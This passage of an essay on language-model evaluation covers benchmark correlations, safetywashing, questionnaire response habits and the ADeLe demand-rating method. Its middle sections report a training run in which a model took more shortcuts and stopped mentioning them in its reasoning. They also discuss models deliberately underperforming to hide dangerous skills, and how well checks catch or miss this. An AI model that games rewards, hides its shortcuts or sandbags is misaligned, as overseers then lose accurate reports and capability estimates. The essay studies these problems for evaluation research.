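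Even the correlation of 0.01 between refusal and truthfulness is hard to interpret. Models that do better on AHB, one of the refusal benchmarks, tend to do worse on TruthfulQA (correlation −0.56). Do-Not-Answer rewards refusals and probably pulls the truthfulness factor the other way, which would bring the overall figure close to zero. The TruthfulQA scorer is also erratic. When the researchers retested the same models, a typical model's result changed on 25% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Strict refusal and truthful answering may therefore be related in a way these two benchmarks can't show.

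### Safety scores that track capability

General capability could also explain some of these scores. In 2024, Ren and colleagues argued that safety benchmark scores often improve just because models become more capable. A developer could then present a more capable model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, dispute this. They gave five models personalities to adopt, such as "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". In some models, scores on safety benchmarks changed while scores on MMLU, the general exam, hardly moved. They conclude that safety benchmarks must measure more than capability.

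That is true, but it doesn't refute Ren's argument, which is about differences between models, whereas Fitz and colleagues changed the behaviour of one model at a time. A prompt that makes a model careless can lower its TruthfulQA score even if nearly all the improvement from one generation of models to the next comes from capability. To show that a new model is safer, a developer would still have to compare it with others of similar capability.

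The personality descriptions also changed GPT-4.1's MMLU scores. The model presumably had the same knowledge as before but was playing a character who answers carelessly. Even scores on an exam in school subjects therefore depend partly on whether the model gives its best answers.

In more recent evidence from the eight benchmarks, the average correlation is only 0.10. If all the scores rose with capability, they would all correlate positively. Capability could still raise some scores and lower others, but if it were the only influence, a single factor should have fitted well, and it did not. So safetywashing can't be the whole explanation for differences in refusal. It remains a serious possibility for TruthfulQA, which was linked with reasoning among Burnell and colleagues' models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not include a capability test, so we can't tell from their results how much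 of each factor is due to capability.

### Questionnaires written for people

Psychologists usually measure propensities with questionnaires, which are easy to give to a language model. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, emotions, values and well-being. Each request contained one statement, and the model replied with a number for how strongly it agreed.

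The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second explained 12%. If the scores from 50 models were unrelated, the first component would explain about 8%. The questionnaires cover traits that psychologists regard as distinct in people, so the human categories fail the grouping criterion here.

Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it partly reflects how readily a model agrees that it has feelings, bodily sensations and an inner life. To test this, they told the models to answer as a typical human would. If models differ mainly in whether they claim human experiences, this instruction should make them agree more on statements about experience. The results broadly fitted this prediction, and a score based on the statements where the instruction reduced disagreement correlated at 0.86 with the component.

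Three psychology students also rated the statements' meaning without seeing the models' answers. Statements about inner life tended towards the high end of the component (standardised coefficient 0.23), while socially desirable statements tended more strongly towards the low end (−0.41). The component may therefore have as much to do with giving flattering answers as with claiming an inner life. Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22% of the variation in how statements related to the component.

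The 47.1% figure probably overstates how much individual answers have in common. Before combining the questionnaires, the researchers reduced each one to a score on its strongest factor. If models share a habit of answering, that habit will tend to be the strongest factor in many of the questionnaires, and the scores will leave out whatever else distinguishes the models.

The result still makes it risky to interpret a model's questionnaire score as a measure of a human trait. The main score from HEXACO, a personality test that includes an honesty scale, correlated at 0.93 with the component, so about 86% of the variance in that score reflects a response habit that appears across many questionnaires. Two models from the same company, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, scored 1.42 and −10.34 on the component, so company policy alone doesn't explain the habit. A more basic problem with measuring honesty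 this way, in people as well as models, is that a dishonest respondent can claim to be honest.

### A penalty that changed what a model reported

Google has described a case in which training changed a model's openness about its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that one training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model.

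During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures mean that for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 at the end. The number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Its use of words related to shortcuts fell much more steeply, so the model may also have started to describe its shortcuts more briefly or in blander terms.

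The penalty is a more likely cause of the drop in the model's mentions of shortcuts than practice, which might have made the shortcuts so routine that the model no longer needed to reason about them. In a comparison run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, these mentions stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Reporting and shortcut-taking moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence that they can change separately. But both are propensities, so the figures don't show whether the model lost any ability to recognise or describe a shortcut. To find out, researchers could ask the trained model to point out the shortcuts in its own work. If it still could, the penalty had changed only what it reported without being asked.

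The CoTControl benchmark directly measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on it than any other current model, and Gemini models generally do better than OpenAI's. A high score means that a model could keep something out of its reasoning, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it does. Most deception benchmarks would miss the change in Google's training run, because failing to mention a shortcut is an omission rather than a false statement.

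### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose in an ordinary ability test, for example to hide a skill that would lead its developer to restrict it. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model can't do the task, though a high score still shows that it can if it hadn't already seen the answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where a falsely low score could be especially dangerous.

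Item response theory provides a partial check. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, as does a person who is cheating or not paying attention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on models they had told to be more cautious than usual under evaluation. The check flagged more than 90% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some of the questions, but just 35% of those in which it changed on all of them. To catch most of the rest, they needed an earlier score from the same model. They warn that a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

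Deliberate underperformance can distort a factor analysis as well as a single score. Suppose that scores on a chemistry test and a computer security test are unrelated across models, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one model in ten deliberately loses 30 points on both tests because its developer might consider either skill dangerous, the scores will correlate at about 0.45. That is as high as the average correlation in a battery of human mental tests, and an analyst could easily mistake it for evidence of a shared ability.

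## Rating what tasks demand instead of sorting models into factors

Factor analysis uses the scores of many models, so a few that underperform on purpose can change the factors for all the rest. An alternative is to have raters judge how much each question demands of particular abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of medicine. Researchers can then find the level of demand at which a given model starts to fail, without needing other models' scores.

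### Why the other models don't matter

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions at level 1, 88% at level 2, 73% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 27% at level 5. Its ability on that scale is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Adding a thousand weak models to the study would leave that figure at 4. Adding them to a factor analysis would change the correlations and could change the factors.

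Unlike an average score, the ability figure also stays the same when the mix of questions changes. With equal numbers of questions at levels 3 and 5, this model would average 50%. If nine in ten were at level 5, it would average about 32%, but its ability would still be 4.

Item response theory produces similar curves, but it estimates each question's difficulty from a group of models' answers, so it cannot estimate the difficulty of a new question until models have answered it.

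### Eighteen scales and where they came from

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues turned this idea into a method called ADeLe, which has 18 demand scales, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). The table's matches between these scales and CHC theory are approximate.

| Kind of demand | Scales | Closest CHC ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; forming concepts and abstractions | Fluid reasoning; quantitative knowledge |
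| Language | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression | Comprehension-knowledge; reading and writing |
| Space | Spatial and physical reasoning | Visual processing |
| Attention | Attention and scanning | Processing speed, loosely |
| Metacognition | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know | None |
| Other minds | Mind modelling and social cognition | None |
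| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge; formal, natural, applied and social sciences | Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unusual the question is); volume (how long it takes) | None |

Another measure, unguessability, is how unlikely a lucky guess is. The ability scales resemble CHC theory because Zhou and colleagues adapted them from earlier lists that drew on it, along with Thurstone's primary mental abilities, research on animal cognition and surveys of AI. They left out memory, which takes up two or three categories in most human schemes.

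Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. In principle, a level reflects how rare success is among people. At level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer, which means that about 26% of people can answer at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. The ratings don't seem to follow this rule. One question gives the size of a picture and asks how long it becomes when someone enlarges its width from 4 cm to 10 cm. Both the human raters and the AI rater put it at level 2 for knowledge of formal science, yet surely far more than 3% of adults could answer it. Zhou and colleagues treat the scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice level 2, but the levels look more like ordered judgements.

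### How a language model rates the questions

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each question on each scale by reading a rubric that described the levels and assigning a number. More than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks required nearly 300,000 ratings, far too many for people to produce.

To check the ratings, a group of people rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, and settled their differences by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model 0.74. If "random" means an even spread over the six levels, 0.86 still allows a typical gap of about 0.9 of a level between GPT-4o's rating and the group's. Agreement is also easier when a question makes no demand on the ability being rated, and for mind modelling, the group and GPT-4o both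 gave 27 of the 50 questions a zero.

When people and GPT-4o disagreed by two levels or more, GPT-4o always gave the higher rating. For example, people rated a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation 0 for applied science, presumably because biology is a natural science, while GPT-4o rated it 4. GPT-4o may have rated how hard the question was instead of which kind of knowledge it needed.

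GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that took the test, so it might misjudge the questions it can't answer. The correlation between its disagreements with people and its own wrong answers averaged −0.06 across the scales, so there was no general problem. But the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, with the highest for applied science, which is more spread than chance would normally produce with 50 questions per scale.

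### From ratings to an ability profile

Most questions make several demands at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model failed to meet. Zhou and colleagues therefore filter the questions. To measure success at level 2 of identifying relevant information, they keep only questions rated 2 on that scale and no higher than 2 on any other. They keep a question about population but drop one about a 58-year-old man. Both are rated 2 on that scale, but the second is also rated 5 for applied science, so a model could easily fail it for lack of knowledge.

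They then fit a falling curve to the success rates and define ability as the area under it. When the curve starts near 100%, this area equals the demand level at which the success rate falls to 50%. The two differ for weak models, which fail even undemanding questions because they can't follow instructions.

The fit includes one made-up data point, a score of zero at level 20, which is weighted as heavily as all the real data combined. The rubrics stop at 5+, so any ability estimate above 5 depends heavily on that point. This matters more for newer models. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right, and the models of late 2026 would get far fewer wrong, leaving fewer failures to fit the curve to.

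The ratings also help explain why some researchers conclude that language models can reason and others that they can't. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, gets nearly everything right on GSM8K's school arithmetic. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scores 62% on the easy half and 13% on the hard half. Someone could argue for either conclusion depending on which result they looked at. The ratings place most of the easy half's reasoning demands around level 3 and most of the hard half's around level 4, so a model whose ability lies between those levels will do well on the easy half and badly on the hard half.

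This explains the direction of the fall better than its size. On a curve like the invented model's, raising every question by a full level would lower a score of 62% only to about 37%, and the average shift in OlymMATH was less than a full level. The real curve may be steeper, or the rising demands on abstraction and metacognition may also contribute.

### One question from rating to prediction

GPT-4o gave the question about the 58-year-old man a 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, and 3 for logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and atypicality. Six scales got a 2, two got a 1 and five, including mind modelling, got a 0. Suppose that a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. The simplest predictor that Zhou and colleagues tried first works out a chance of success on each scale,

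*σ*(*aᵢ* − *dᵢ*).

Here *aᵢ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is the question's demand and *σ* is the same curve as in item response theory. The chance is 27% for applied science, 50% for natural science, 73% where the demand is 3, and 98% where it is 0. The predictor then combines the 18 chances with *u*, the chance of a lucky guess:

predicted success = ((Σ*ᵢ* *σ*(*aᵢ* − *dᵢ*)^*r* + *u*^*r*) / 19)^(1/*r*).

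The team tried three values of *r*, and 0.25 gave the best ranking of the questions. If nobody could guess the answer, the formula predicts a 66% chance of success.

That figure is hard to believe. If the model's ability in applied science were 1 instead of 4, its chance on that scale would fall to 2%, but the overall prediction would fall only to 60%. The formula lets the model's spare ability in spatial reasoning and social cognition make up for medical knowledge it doesn't have. It also treats guessing as another ability, so it never predicts more than 81% on a question that can't be guessed, however capable the model is.

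The main predictor avoids these problems. It is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learns from each model's past answers which ratings tend to go with failure, and a tree can learn that too high a demand on one scale is enough to make the model fail.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, from tasks it had not seen, and from benchmarks it had not seen. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the predictor separates questions the model got right from those it got wrong (guessing gives 0.5). The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

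| Information about each question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Five of the scales and unguessability | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |

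(Two captions in the study's supplement appear to be swapped, so the last two columns for general difficulty and Bloom's taxonomy follow the pattern of its other results.)

These are good results for a method that doesn't use the model's answer to the question it is predicting. On familiar tasks, the predicted chances were also nearly perfectly calibrated, so models got about 70% of questions right where the predictor gave them a 70% chance. Two predictors based on the question text, one using word vectors and the other a Llama model, were noticeably worse calibrated. The fall to 0.747 on new benchmarks matters more to a company with its own kind of work, because its tasks will probably resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar one.

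Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. Much of what makes benchmark questions hard for models therefore has little to do with the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Benchmark designers often make questions harder by making them longer or more obscure.

### Whether the scales can be told apart

Any scale that tracks difficulty will produce an ability score. If gloomy questions happened to be harder, a scale for gloominess would give every model an ability score too. Zhou and colleagues chose their scales in advance, so the method can't reveal where a model's abilities divide. At most, the predictions can show whether the scales carry separate information.

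A single rating of general difficulty achieves about two-thirds of the full set's improvement over guessing on familiar tasks, and about four-fifths on new benchmarks. Cutting the full set to five scales and unguessability barely reduces the improvement on new benchmarks. The scale that helped most on average was knowing what one does and doesn't know, which is odd because most of the questions have one correct answer. A rater asked how hard it is to be sure of an answer may in effect be rating how hard the question is.

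The advantage of 18 ratings over one could also come from averaging. A single rating from 1 to 5 is coarse and noisy, and the mean of 18 ratings would be finer and less noisy even if all 18 measured the same thing. A fairer test would compare the full profile with that mean.

Still, the scales don't seem to be interchangeable. Logical reasoning was the second most useful measure for predicting the Llama models' results, but it didn't make the top ten for the DeepSeek models, which developers had trained to reason at length. If all the scales measured general difficulty, their ranking should have been similar for both groups. Logical demands probably no longer determined which of these questions the DeepSeek models failed.

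### Human categories in the rater

A rater trained on human text will tend to apply human categories, and here the researchers wanted it to. They wrote the rubrics for people to understand, judged the raters by their agreement with people, and acknowledge that every taxonomy of this kind reflects a culture. High agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the term "logical reasoning" much as people do, but not that logical reasoning is a distinct ability in GPT-4o.

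This would be a serious weakness where people and models find different things hard, as with counting objects in pictures. ADeLe covers only text so far, but a similar scale for vision would give counting questions a low level, and strong models would still fail them. The random forest could partly correct for this by learning that a particular model fails at low levels of visual demand, and the ability profile would also show a visual weakness. But no human rubric could reveal a difficulty that people had never noticed because they don't share it.

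### Situational awareness and propensities

None of the 18 scales covers situational awareness. Mind modelling and knowing what one knows come closest, but neither includes working out whether a conversation is a test. A new scale could rate how much a question requires a model to know about itself. Recognition of tests would be harder to rate, because the clues are often in the setting and not in the question.

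The scales don't cover propensities either, so the method can mistake unwillingness for inability. A model that refuses to explain a simple chemical reaction gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the chemistry. Zhou and colleagues note that safety applications may need scales for propensities, where a higher score is not always better. A co-author, who admits to a likely bias, argues in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that adding such scales could help evaluate alignment and control. Public rubrics also make deliberate underperformance easier. A dishonest developer could use them to choose which questions a capable model should fail so that it has the believable profile of a weaker model.

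### Ratings and factors compared

Zhou and colleagues argue that factors are unreliable because the model population keeps changing, noting that Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac reached different conclusions only months apart. Those two studies also used different benchmarks, so the choice of models may not be the only reason they disagree. ADeLe's ability scores don't depend on which other models are tested, but they do depend on the rater and, as Zhou and colleagues concede, on which demands tend to occur together in the questions.

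| Test of a category | Factor analysis | Demand ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Tests it directly | Assume the categories in advance |
| Stability | Factors can change with the models and benchmarks | Categories stay the same because the researchers fixed them, which is no evidence for them |
| Separability | Can't show it | Can't show it alone, but could measure which abilities an experiment changes |
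| Prediction | Scores of whole benchmarks | Success on single questions, including new ones |

The ratings are clearly better suited to predicting failures. A hospital could rate each incoming question and send a doctor the ones beyond a model's ability, whereas a factor score would be the same for every question.

The choice is less clear for comparing models. A buyer who wants a rough ranking can use a general index, which takes little effort. Ratings of task demands are more useful when the work is specialised. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the aim of such ratings as linking performance to a model's specific strengths and weaknesses.

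Demand ratings and factor analysis can both find redundant tests, but of different kinds. Zhou and colleagues removed questions whose ratings closely resembled those of others and got nearly the same ability profiles from 6,179 questions as from the full set. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks. Factor analysis finds benchmarks that rank models in the same order, even if one is about law and the other about chemistry. A leaderboard could drop either one and keep its ranking, but a law firm would still need the questions about law.
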